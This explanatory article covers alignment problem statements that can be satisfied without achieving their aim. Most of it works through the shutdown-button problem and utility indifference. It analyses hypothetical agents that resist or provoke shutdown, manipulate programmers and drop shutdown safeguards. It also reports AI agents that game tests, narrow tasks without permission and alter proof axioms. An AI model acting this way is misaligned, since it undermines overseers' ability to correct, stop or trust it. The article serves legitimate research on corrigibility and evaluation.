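# Alignment problem statements that can be solved without achieving their purpose

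## What a problem statement is and how it can part from its purpose

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend and keeping them open to human correction. Many of its concepts, such as honesty in a machine or a machine's acceptance of correction, have no settled definition. To make progress anyway, researchers write problem statements, which are formal or semi-formal descriptions of what would count as a solution, precise enough for others to work on.

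Each problem statement has a motivation, which is what the people who posed the problem wanted a solution to achieve. A solver may meet every stated condition, without making any mistake, and still not achieve what those people wanted.

### Why researchers write problem statements

One reason is to divide labour. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, explicitly plans to do this. Its alignment team sketches the argument and evidence that a developer would need to show that a system is safe, then looks for gaps. According to UK AISI's research agenda of May 2025, many of these gaps can become well-defined subproblems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. The institute can then fund specialists who have never worked on alignment. The team thinks that most of the questions do not depend on progress elsewhere, and that a newcomer can understand them without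 knowing the full safety argument. *Our priority research areas*, a list of questions that UK AISI wants to fund, advises readers to click ahead to their own discipline rather than read straight through.

This saves a lot of time. But a complexity theorist who has never seen the safety argument can work only from the statement, and is unlikely to notice a missing condition.

Precision also makes progress easier to check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods, points out that most people cannot audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but that the theorem itself is short. If mathematicians write both in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, human readers can concentrate on the few lines that state the theorem, though an error in those lines then matters more.

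Writing a problem statement also tests whether the writer understands the problem. An Alignment Forum entry, *unbounded analysis*, argues that people who cannot state a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power are in some sense confused about the problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) took a similar approach in *Corrigibility*. They studied agents with a shutdown button because this gave them a small formal model of a larger question, and they did not expect to fit such buttons to real machines.

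More recently, researchers have begun to write problem statements for AI systems to solve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose handing well-specified problems to AI agents, because time people spend on them is time taken from vaguer, riskier bets that need human judgement. A LessWrong post, *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, lists what makes a problem suitable, including work that many agents can do in parallel, short sub-problems, and a purpose that AI companies can readily understand. It also warns that research can be free of errors and still miss what matters if nobody knows the right thing to measure. In its example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, a method that accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of some behaviour might look impressive, but the part that researchers care about may only appear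 at 99 per cent or beyond.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. They argue that alignment has an unusually large share of fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous system and watch whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how far the results apply to a dangerous system in deployment. Writing a problem statement turns a fuzzy task into a crisp one, and the writer has to decide what to leave out.

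### The forms a statement takes

Most problem statements in alignment take one of four forms:

- A list of desiderata sets out conditions that a solution must meet together, such as the five that Soares and colleagues wrote for an agent with a shutdown button.
- A loss function is a formula that assigns a number to each candidate, and a training procedure searches for a candidate with a low number; one such formula penalizes a probe (a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations) for inconsistent answers to a statement and its negation.
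- A score grades finished work on a test, as with the "performance gap recovered" of Wen and colleagues, which is 0 if a strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct labels.
- A theorem, or a conjecture awaiting one, calls for a proof: UK AISI asks whether anyone can remove a factor from a bound on the computation that one player needs in a debate protocol (a training game designed so that honest answers win), or else show that the bound is tight.

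Losses and scores come in degrees, whereas a condition is either met or not and a theorem is either proved or not. This makes scores convenient for automated work, because an agent can try something, read the number and try again. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the purpose of benchmarks as translating abstract alignment challenges into measurable tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that search for ways to train misbehaviour out of models. It scored the agents by "safety headroom closed", the fraction of the gap between a model's baseline and perfect performance that a method closes.

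### Agents, utility and Goodhart's law

Several of these statements concern an agent, which here means any system that chooses actions in the light of what it observes. Theorists often describe an agent's preferences by a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows what will follow from an action, it compares expected utilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

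E[U; a] = Σ p(o; a) · U(a, o)

where the sum runs over every observation *o* that might follow. A coin toss worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer a certain 6 to the toss. Only comparisons count. Doubling all the numbers, or adding 100 to each, changes no decision. Anything that the utility function leaves out also has no weight in the decision, however much the designers care about it.

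Designers who leave something out run into Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sets out a formal version that draws on earlier proofs by El-Mhamdi and co-authors. Let G be what the designers want, M the measure they use in its place, and ξ = M − G the discrepancy between them. Suppose the designers keep only the candidates that score highest on M and gradually raise the cutoff. The effect on G depends largely on whether G or ξ has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more often. If G does, the top scorers are still mostly good candidates, and selection remains useful. If ξ does, the top scorers are increasingly candidates for which the measure is badly wrong, so further selection stops helping, and in the worst case G falls as M rises.

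The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues use a plausibility argument to extend the lesson to general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the goal and so nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy from it. For problem statements, it is enough to make the weaker claim that a solver becomes more likely to reach something the statement failed to exclude as it searches harder.

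### The evolved oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a small hardware experiment that shows the effect. Layzell was trying to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Layzell wanted a precise frequency without them, so he used a genetic algorithm to design the circuit. This is a program that generates candidates, recombines the best scorers and repeats. Each candidate connected up to ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and the program tested it as a physical circuit, not in simulation.

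The choice of score caused some difficulty. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so a score for oscillation alone gave the algorithm nothing to select. Layzell therefore gave credit for the strength of the output signal even if the signal was only noise. Write *a* for the average amplitude and *f* for the average frequency. At 60 Hz or below, the score was simply *a*. Above that it was

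a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

with a target of 25 kHz and a constant *k*. Here f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart, so their ratio is close to 1 when the frequency is steady. The last factor is largest when the frequency is on target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

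Soares and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call unforeseen solutions, outcomes that meet the letter of a goal but violate its spirit. The radio circuits satisfied the scoring formula but would have failed a direct check for stable oscillation. The genuine oscillators are in some ways more instructive, because they reached the target frequency, which was the stated aim, but were still fragile. Bird and Layzell report that swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits worked only until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The formula did not require a design that would survive a change of parts or surroundings.

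Whether a result counts as a failure depends on the purpose behind the request. Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio. They were interested in how new kinds of sensor can arise, so a circuit that had acquired one without being instructed to was a finding.

### Wrong solutions, exploited rewards and incomplete statements

Three kinds of failure look alike from a distance, and the remedy differs for each.

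A solution may simply be wrong, for example because a proof has a gap or a researcher did less than the task required. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific problems, inspected 64 of 105 submissions and found many such cases. One recurring fault was that agents, without permission, replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. The task specifications were detailed, so anyone who compares such a submission with its specification can see what is missing.

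Reward exploitation arises in training, when a system learns to collect its reward in a way its developers never intended. The standard example, which Maier and colleagues repeat, is an agent for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to pick up rewards and never finished the race. The agent did very well on its objective, but the designers had specified the wrong objective. Maier and colleagues distinguish this from a model that falls short of its training objective because its data were finite or its training stopped early.

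An incomplete problem statement can fail to serve its purpose even when no trained system is involved. A conscientious mathematician with no reward to exploit may prove exactly what the statement requires. However many referees check the proof against the statement, they will find no error. The people who posed the problem have to compare the solution with their original motivation, which they may never have written down, and then repair the statement.

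When the solver is an AI system, a score in the problem statement acts as a reward, so reward exploitation becomes relevant again. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tests hard to game, and their agents still raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. It can be unclear how to classify such a result, but a reasonable rule is to call the solution wrong if the statement ruled out the trick, and otherwise to call the statement incomplete. The same rule applies to what *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) calls formal proof cheating, in which an AI system satisfies the formal criteria for a proof by altering the axioms or definitions. A statement that fixes its definitions rules this out, but one that leaves them for the solver to fill in may not.

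Omissions probably matter more with AI solvers than with human ones. Human specialists often fill a gap in a statement from shared context, and AI systems typically have less of it. UK AISI also estimates that the number of valid answers to an open-ended request grows exponentially with the length of the input, so a system with its own aims could choose among them to suit those aims. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without such aims, training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. This is a concern for anyone who gives an AI system a list of conditions without knowing whether an honest solution exists.

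Reading the output carefully is only a partial defence. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents on 100 research tasks, agents routinely reached the stated goal through circular validation or by substituting one metric for another, and their reports often looked correct.

### Ways in which a correct solution can miss its purpose

At least six kinds of flaw can open a gap between a problem statement and its motivation:

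- A term that researchers add to cancel one incentive creates a new incentive somewhere else.
- An assumption in the statement does the work that the solution was supposed to do.
- An agent satisfies a condition on its own conduct by handing the task to another agent that the condition does not cover.
- Too many different objects satisfy the condition, and it offers no way to pick out the few that anyone wanted.
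- The formal claim differs from the claim its writer had in mind, so a valid proof settles a different question.
- A method earns a high score in the setting where researchers measured it, and the gain does not transfer to the setting they cared about.

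## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that stops when its operators press a button and otherwise does its work. Soares and colleagues posed it in 2015. They identified a condition that seemed likely to keep such an agent from interfering with the button, and gave a formula that meets the condition exactly. They then showed that an agent with this formula would do nothing to protect its ability to shut down. It would also still interfere with the button in some cases, because the term they added to cancel one incentive created another.

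### The problem and its five desiderata

An agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will expect fewer paperclips if it is shut down. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why putting a shutdown routine in the agent's code does not solve this problem. If the agent can edit its own code, it would work out that the routine would lead to fewer paperclips, and would delete the routine.

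Soares and colleagues considered two simple remedies and rejected both. The first is to leave the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it learns what people want. They imagined an agent meant to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The second remedy is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. An agent that still gains from deception would then have a reason to look for methods that the definition of "deception" does not cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has this incentive, and they thought it unwise to build one that does and then try to block each way of acting on it.

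In their model, the agent takes an action, a1, makes an observation, o, and then takes a second action, a2. The observation shows whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button and may show other things too. The agent's utility function, U(a1, o, a2), depends on all three. The agent plans backwards. It finds the a2 with the highest utility for each a1 and o, then picks the a1 with the highest expected utility, given what it would do later.

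The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes normal work. It is their first attempt to state their own goals and may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards a safe shutdown. The task is to combine the two into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
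3. U must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U must give the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

Soares and colleagues present these as minimum requirements, because they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. They also assume that somebody can write down U_S, which they admit is unrealistic. For example, an agent that is constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it abandoned its heavy machinery at once. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

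### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

A natural first attempt is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. In the simplest version, U_S is a constant c if the agent shuts down and some lower number if it carries on. The agent will then shut down after a press, as the first desideratum requires. The problem arises earlier, when the agent chooses a1 and can still affect whether anyone presses the button.

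Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has three possible first actions. Normal work is worth 100 under U_N if no press comes, and there is an even chance of a press. Distracting the programmers costs 1 unit of work and cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. Alarming them also costs 1 unit, but raises the chance to 90 per cent. The expected utility of each action is the value of the work times the chance of no press, plus c times the chance of a press:

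| First action | c = 0 | c = 100 | c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Distract the programmers | 89.1 | 99.1 | 109.1 |
| Alarm the programmers | 9.9 | 99.9 | 189.9 |

If shutdown is worth nothing, the agent does best by distracting the programmers. Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues generalizes this. If c, the utility of shutdown, is low enough, the agent will prefer any given action that makes a button press less likely to its normal work, even if the action sacrifices utility. Under Theorem 2, the agent will sacrifice utility to bring about a press if c is high enough. They regard the second case as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

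In this example, the agent prefers distraction when c is below 97.75 and alarm when c is above 100.25. Between those values it leaves the button alone. The safe range narrows when manipulation reduces utility by less. If each manipulative action reduced utility by 0.01 instead of 1, c would have to lie between about 99.978 and 100.003. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest setting c equal to the most utility the agent could obtain without a press, which is 100 here.

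A constant that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown may stop doing so when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects more utility from continuing than from shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the opposite case, in which an agent suffers a setback, expects less utility from its normal work, and tries to press the button to collect the utility of shutdown.

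### The indifference formula

The next idea is to replace the constant with a correction that adjusts to the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted this from work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors. They define the combined utility function as

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if there is no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if there is a press

where the correction term is

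f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The vertical bar means "given that". The first part of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from normal work if no press came, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects from U_S after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

The programmers can work out the agent's later behaviour before they calculate f, so the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on that behaviour and the behaviour depends on U, which contains f. The value of f(a1) is the same for every choice of a2. Adding it to all the options after a press therefore leaves their order unchanged, and the agent chooses whichever a2 is best under U_S.

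What does the agent expect from a first action a1? If no press comes, U is simply U_N, so

E[U | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

If a press comes, the agent gets U_S plus the correction:

E[U | press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)

= E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

= E[U_N | no press; a1].

The two cases are worth the same. Let q be the probability of a press after a1. Then

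E[U; a1] = (1 − q) · E[U_N | no press; a1] + q · E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

The probability q no longer acts as a weight. In the earlier example, normal work now scores 100 while distraction and alarm score 99 each, so the agent works normally.

By Theorem 3, after a press the agent acts exactly as if U_S were its utility function, so it shuts down. By Theorem 4, the agent prefers one first action to another if it has a higher value of E[U_N | no press; a1], so it will not give up any of this quantity just to make a press more or less likely. By Theorem 5, before the observation the agent behaves like one that maximizes U_N and believes no press will come, and if none comes, it continues to maximize U_N.

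A designer may sometimes want an agent to act on a false belief. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) lists "effective disbelief", where an agent behaves as if some event could never happen, among three goals that a designer might pursue. With a shutdown button, though, effective disbelief means that the agent does not plan for the one event the button exists to handle.

Theorem 4 also covers only actions that sacrifice some normal work to shift the chance of a press, and Soares and colleagues warn that this does not define manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. This action fits the formal description but is harmless. Conversely, an agent may disable a button without sacrificing any normal work. One forum commenter imagined programmers who press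 the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, and an agent that takes the arm apart for metal to make paperclips, which leaves the programmers unable to press the button.

### Managing the news

The first serious failure comes from the words "given that there is no press". An agent can raise E[U_N | no press; a1] by doing better work, but also by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly, since the bad outcomes then no longer count towards the average.

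Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The agent observes both how the coin landed and whether the shutdown button was pressed. It can either watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, a toss without a press is equally likely to be heads or tails:

E[U; watch] = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5.

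If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Given that there is no press, heads is certain:

E[U; arm] = 1 · 10 + 0 · 0 = 10.

So the agent builds the arm. The extra 5 comes from the correction term. Suppose that U_S gives 0 for a proper shutdown. With the arm in place, f = 10 − 0 = 10. On heads, the agent carries on and gets 10 from U_N. On tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and U gives it 0 + 10 = 10. The agent therefore gets 10 however the coin lands. The arm doesn't make heads more likely, and the programmers gain only an agent that shuts itself down half the time.

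The same reasoning makes poor gambles attractive. Consider a lottery ticket that costs 1 and has a one in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000. Its ordinary expected value is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so a sensible agent would refuse it. An agent with the indifference formula could buy the ticket and build a device that presses the button if the ticket loses. Given that the button isn't pressed, the ticket has won, so the plan is worth 999 under the formula. Soares and colleagues conclude that such an agent might take wild risks and bring about its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

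They describe this as managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticize evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Building the arm is good news in this sense because it guarantees that if the button is not pressed, the coin will have landed heads.

As a result, the agent violates both desiderata on interference with the button. Installing the arm that presses the button on tails violates the third, which forbids causing a press. Now suppose someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. Given no press, the coin has landed tails, so leaving the arm in place is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. The agent therefore removes the arm, which violates the second desideratum by preventing a press.

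In practice, the news would often be about the agent's own success, so this may not be as harmless as it seems with a coin. The programmers might plan to press the button if the agent obtains something it values highly under U_N, because they do not trust U_N. The agent would then have an incentive to change the programmers' minds. An agent that cannot reach the button might also commit to doing something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that the programmers press the button for it.

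Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2014), recalled in the LessWrong discussion *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* that the authors took a little while to notice this problem in their first version. Readers of the post proposed repairs, some of which remove the incentive to manage the news.

### Giving up the ability to shut down

The second failure concerns subagents, and Soares and colleagues thought it would be harder to fix. They imagined an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. The agent could write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, or leave this feature out.

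Suppose that leaving it out saves a trivial amount of time. With invented numbers, U_N is 100 for the careful version and 100.01 for the careless one. After a press, U_S is 0 for the careful version, because everything stops as it should, and minus one million for the careless version, because the machines keep going. The chance of a press is one half.

Without any correction term, the choice would be easy. The careful version would be worth 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 0 = 50, and the careless version roughly minus 500,000. With the correction term, the calculation after a press becomes:

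- Careful software: f = 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent gets 0 + 100 = 100.
- Careless software: f = 100.01 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,100.01, so the agent gets −1,000,000 + 1,000,100.01 = 100.01.

The agent chooses the careless software because it ends up 0.01 ahead whether or not anyone presses the button. If a press has worse consequences under U_S, the correction grows to offset them, so raising the penalty to a billion would not change the agent's choice.

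Theorem 6 states that the agent prefers an action that is better under U_N by some amount ε, even if it is worse under U_S by some amount δ, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. U_S is assumed to assign low utility to anything that removes the ability to shut down the agent, but that penalty cannot outweigh any gain under U_N. An agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code would therefore not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep that ability.

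*Corrigibility* traces the failure to a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata, which suggests that a better correction term would not avoid it. A true maximizer of U_N would take the extra 0.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed must take it too. To preserve its shutdown behaviour, the agent must sometimes accept less U_N, but the desiderata don't specify how much less. The paper notes that "at all costs" would be a poor answer, because the agent might then spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

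*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a related failure in a different model, where a robot is uncertain what a human wants and learns from the human's behaviour. It tested a simple version of indifference that gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected to receive from the moment it reached a state with a live button. Since this reward depends on the robot already being in that state, the robot may still prefer to avoid the state, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

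### What the formula met

Utility indifference made the agent expect the same utility whether or not the shutdown button was pressed, and it ruled out one formal class of manipulative actions. Meeting this narrower condition did not solve the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues had posed it, and they never claimed that it did.

*Corrigibility* (2015) concludes that utility indifference fully meets only the first desideratum. The agent meets the fifth in a sense, because it maximizes U_N until the button is pressed, but it does so as if no press could come. It fails the second and third because it can manage the news, and it fails the fourth entirely. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) largely agrees, and emphasizes the proof that the 2015 designs do not meet the fourth.

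The second and third desiderata forbid incentives to influence the button, but the narrower condition that replaced them does not achieve this purpose. It only requires two averages to be equal, and they can remain equal while the agent decides which outcomes go into each. The replacement was reasonable, since every failure found up to then came from a difference between the two averages.

A reader commenting on the Arbital article raised a broader objection. The reader had understood corrigibility research to be about a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model, and thought that indifference would not address this however well it worked, because it treats only the symptoms. "Corrigibility" (2015) similarly describes its ideal as a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, and says that formalizing one is still far off. An agent with the indifference formula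 has no doubts about U_N. It accepts shutdown because the correction term makes up for whatever it would lose.

Some later work changes the statement or adds assumptions to it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can guarantee a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the human can still shut down the agent and any subagents, whatever the agent did earlier. Theorem 6 gives a reason to doubt that assumption, and *Human Control* itself notes that indifferent agents do not prepare for shutdown and may build incorrigible subagents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent avoid causing shutdown requests, because an agent should perhaps encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Under that version, the arm that presses the button on tails might break no rule, though removing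 an arm that presses it on heads still could. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that even a weak indifference condition conflicts with a modest requirement on how an agent bets.

### Armstrong's proposal and the offset on Arbital

The idea of indifference is older than the shutdown problem. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives before defecting. But if it valued being destroyed as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to seize them, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler.

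Armstrong's formula has one utility function, u, instead of two. Let X be a chance event with two outcomes, 1 and 0, where 1 sets off the explosives. Group together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, call the worlds where X = 1 E1 and the worlds where X = 0 E0, and write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility in each. The new utility function v equals u everywhere except in E1, where

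v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

This raises or lowers the utility of the E1 worlds so that their average matches that of the E0 worlds. Armstrong proves that, until X, an agent that maximizes v is indifferent to how likely the explosion is.

The proposal depends on the choice of X. Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. He warns that if the AI worked out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, the formula would require it to divide zero by zero. This can happen if an arm always presses a button when a coin lands tails, because no world in which the coin has landed tails has an unpressed button. A quantum measurement rules out such arrangements, but a shutdown button cannot, because people press it in response to what they see, which the agent affects.

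Armstrong also cautioned that a self-improving AI might not keep the correction when it rewrote its utility function, though he thought it probably would if it had no special reason to drop it. For example, the AI might raise the value of defection in worlds where X never happens, which would satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose.

Arbital credits Armstrong with the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility, and restates it for two utility functions, U_X for normal behaviour and U_Y for suspension. If somebody presses the switch, the agent receives U_Y plus an offset θ, defined as

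θ = (highest expected utility attainable under U_X) − (highest expected utility attainable under U_Y).

The 2010 formula instead compares averages over worlds with a shared history and does not use the best attainable result. If the agent can get 100 from normal work and 20 from suspension, then θ = 80 and a button press is worth 20 + 80 = 100.

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, found a dilemma in this version once the agent makes several decisions in sequence, because θ changes as the agent's prospects change. If the agent judges the future by its current θ, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different value, so its preferences will be inconsistent over time. If it allows for the changes in θ, it can gain by lowering U_Y. Suppose it removes its own shutdown function, so that the best it can do after a press falls from 20 to −1,000. Then θ rises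 from 80 to 1,100, and a press is still worth 100. If the removal also raises the value of normal work to 101, a press is worth 101 as well, and the agent goes ahead with the removal. According to Arbital, the warning sign is that U_Y appears in θ with a minus sign. In the 2015 paper, f subtracts U_S in the same way, and Theorem 6 describes the same result.

One alternative on the same page avoids the subtraction by fixing the weights. The agent treats the chance of a press as 25 per cent whatever it does, and maximizes

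0.75 · E[U_X | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_Y | press; a].

The agent cannot gain by changing the actual chance of a press, but it can gain by making an unpressed button evidence of a good outcome. Arbital's example is an asteroid with a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose a miss is worth 100 under U_X, a hit 0, and suspension 20 whether or not the asteroid hits. The score gives a weight of 0.75 to the button staying unpressed and 0.25 to a press. If the agent does nothing to link the button to the asteroid, the score is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 20 = 5.75. If it commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, an unpressed button guarantees a miss, and the score rises to 0.75 · 100 + 0.25 · 20 = 80, even though the asteroid is just as likely to hit as before.

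### A solution found in minutes

More than a decade later, the problem still looks easy to some people when they first see it. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes workshops on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked. No participant came up with a really good idea, though one was a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The page also describes a clever fix, which it doesn't name, that amounts to making the agent believe the button can't be pressed. This gives the agent an incentive to terrify the user after every setback.

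Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important [IABIED Resources]*, reposted this account on LessWrong. One reader took it as a challenge and reported in a comment that they had found a promising idea within seconds, seen no faults in it after a few more minutes, and then written a quick post. Another forum member suggested comparing the idea with Armstrong's old papers. It turned out to be very similar to utility indifference, with a known adjustment to avoid managing the news, and the reader withdrew the post because the idea was not new.

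The comment explains the idea with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his payment changes by whatever amount keeps his expected reward the same from where he is standing. Suppose someone presses the button at 10 pm, when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral. He would have earned £100 at the bridge, so he will now earn £90 at the cathedral plus £10 in compensation.

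The adjustment makes the compensation depend on Bob's circumstances at the moment of the press. This removes the reward for building the arm in the coin example. Once the coin has landed tails, carrying on is worth 0, so the compensation for a press is also 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5, the same as watching.

The reader claimed that this fully solves the narrow problem of swapping between two goals without giving the AI an incentive to control the button, and wondered why the book still treats it as open. The claim is plausible for the problem as the reader worded it, although failing to find a fault in a few minutes is weak evidence, since the 2015 researchers also missed one at first. But the website's version of the problem also requires the AI to preserve the code for swapping goals when it has the chance to edit it, and to install the same button in any robots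 it builds.

According to the comment, Bob would not take a route that was one minute longer but passed close to both landmarks, leaving him ready for either destination. He would stay on the shorter route because the payment would make up the difference if the button sent him to the cathedral. An AI with the same incentives would not spend a minute putting a button in its robots.

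## What later shutdown proposals guarantee and what they assume

The adjustment in the London example fixes the compensation when the button is pressed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already used it to build an agent that, according to the paper, meets all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues. Other researchers have dropped compensation and tried a different learning rule, a robot that is unsure what people want, or an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Most of these proposals come with a proof, but the proofs usually cover less than the whole shutdown problem, and some assume that the button will keep working.

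### Compensation at the moment of the press

The 2019 design operates in a toy world where an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying the public. Its reward is 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People slowly turn against petrol cars, and after the sixth step they press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. An agent without correction lobbies them to wait. If each round of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent puts it off until the end of the simulation.

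The correction is a single payment at the press:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world when the press comes. V_N(x) is the future reward the agent could expect from that state if its normal goals stayed in force, and V_S(x) is the reward it can expect under the new goals. After a press, the agent expects to earn V_S(x) from its work plus the correction f, which together equal V_N(x), so it neither gains nor loses from the press. With this correction, the agent stopped lobbying at every strength in the comparison, and the press came on time.

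Like the 2015 agent, this one plans as if no one will press the button. In one simulation, the equipment for electric cars will break at step ten unless the agent gives up one car at step three to protect the equipment. The corrected agent keeps the car, and soon after the button press it has nothing left to build with. The paper therefore adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain whatever it needs to shut down successfully. It enforces this with a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the post-press goals could no longer earn at least 5. With the penalty, the agent protects the equipment and no longer builds a second petrol assembly line that ignores stop signals.

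The paper's claim to meet all the desiderata rests on engineering as well as the formula. Engineering is needed for the second and third, which concern interference with the button. When tampering with the button cut that step's car production by 1 per cent, the agent left it alone. When tampering had no effect on production, the agent was indifferent, and when it raised production by 1 per cent, the agent pressed the button or disabled it. Designers must therefore make sure that tampering always hinders the agent's task. One suggestion is a remote centre that keeps sending the agent encrypted permission to continue, so that people can stop the agent by no longer sending it.

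A milder version of the problem with the little arm from the coin example also remains. If building the arm takes no resources and the odds of the gamble are better than even, the agent takes the gamble with the arm attached, which causes a button press whenever it loses. The paper's remedy is again to make arms take a lot of resources to build.

The fourth desideratum may fail for a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The new goals penalize only finished petrol cars, so the agent incurs no penalty for building an engine factory that can't be stopped. The paper assumes that advanced agents will want stoppable subagents anyway, because their plans may change. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future agents, not part of the proof.

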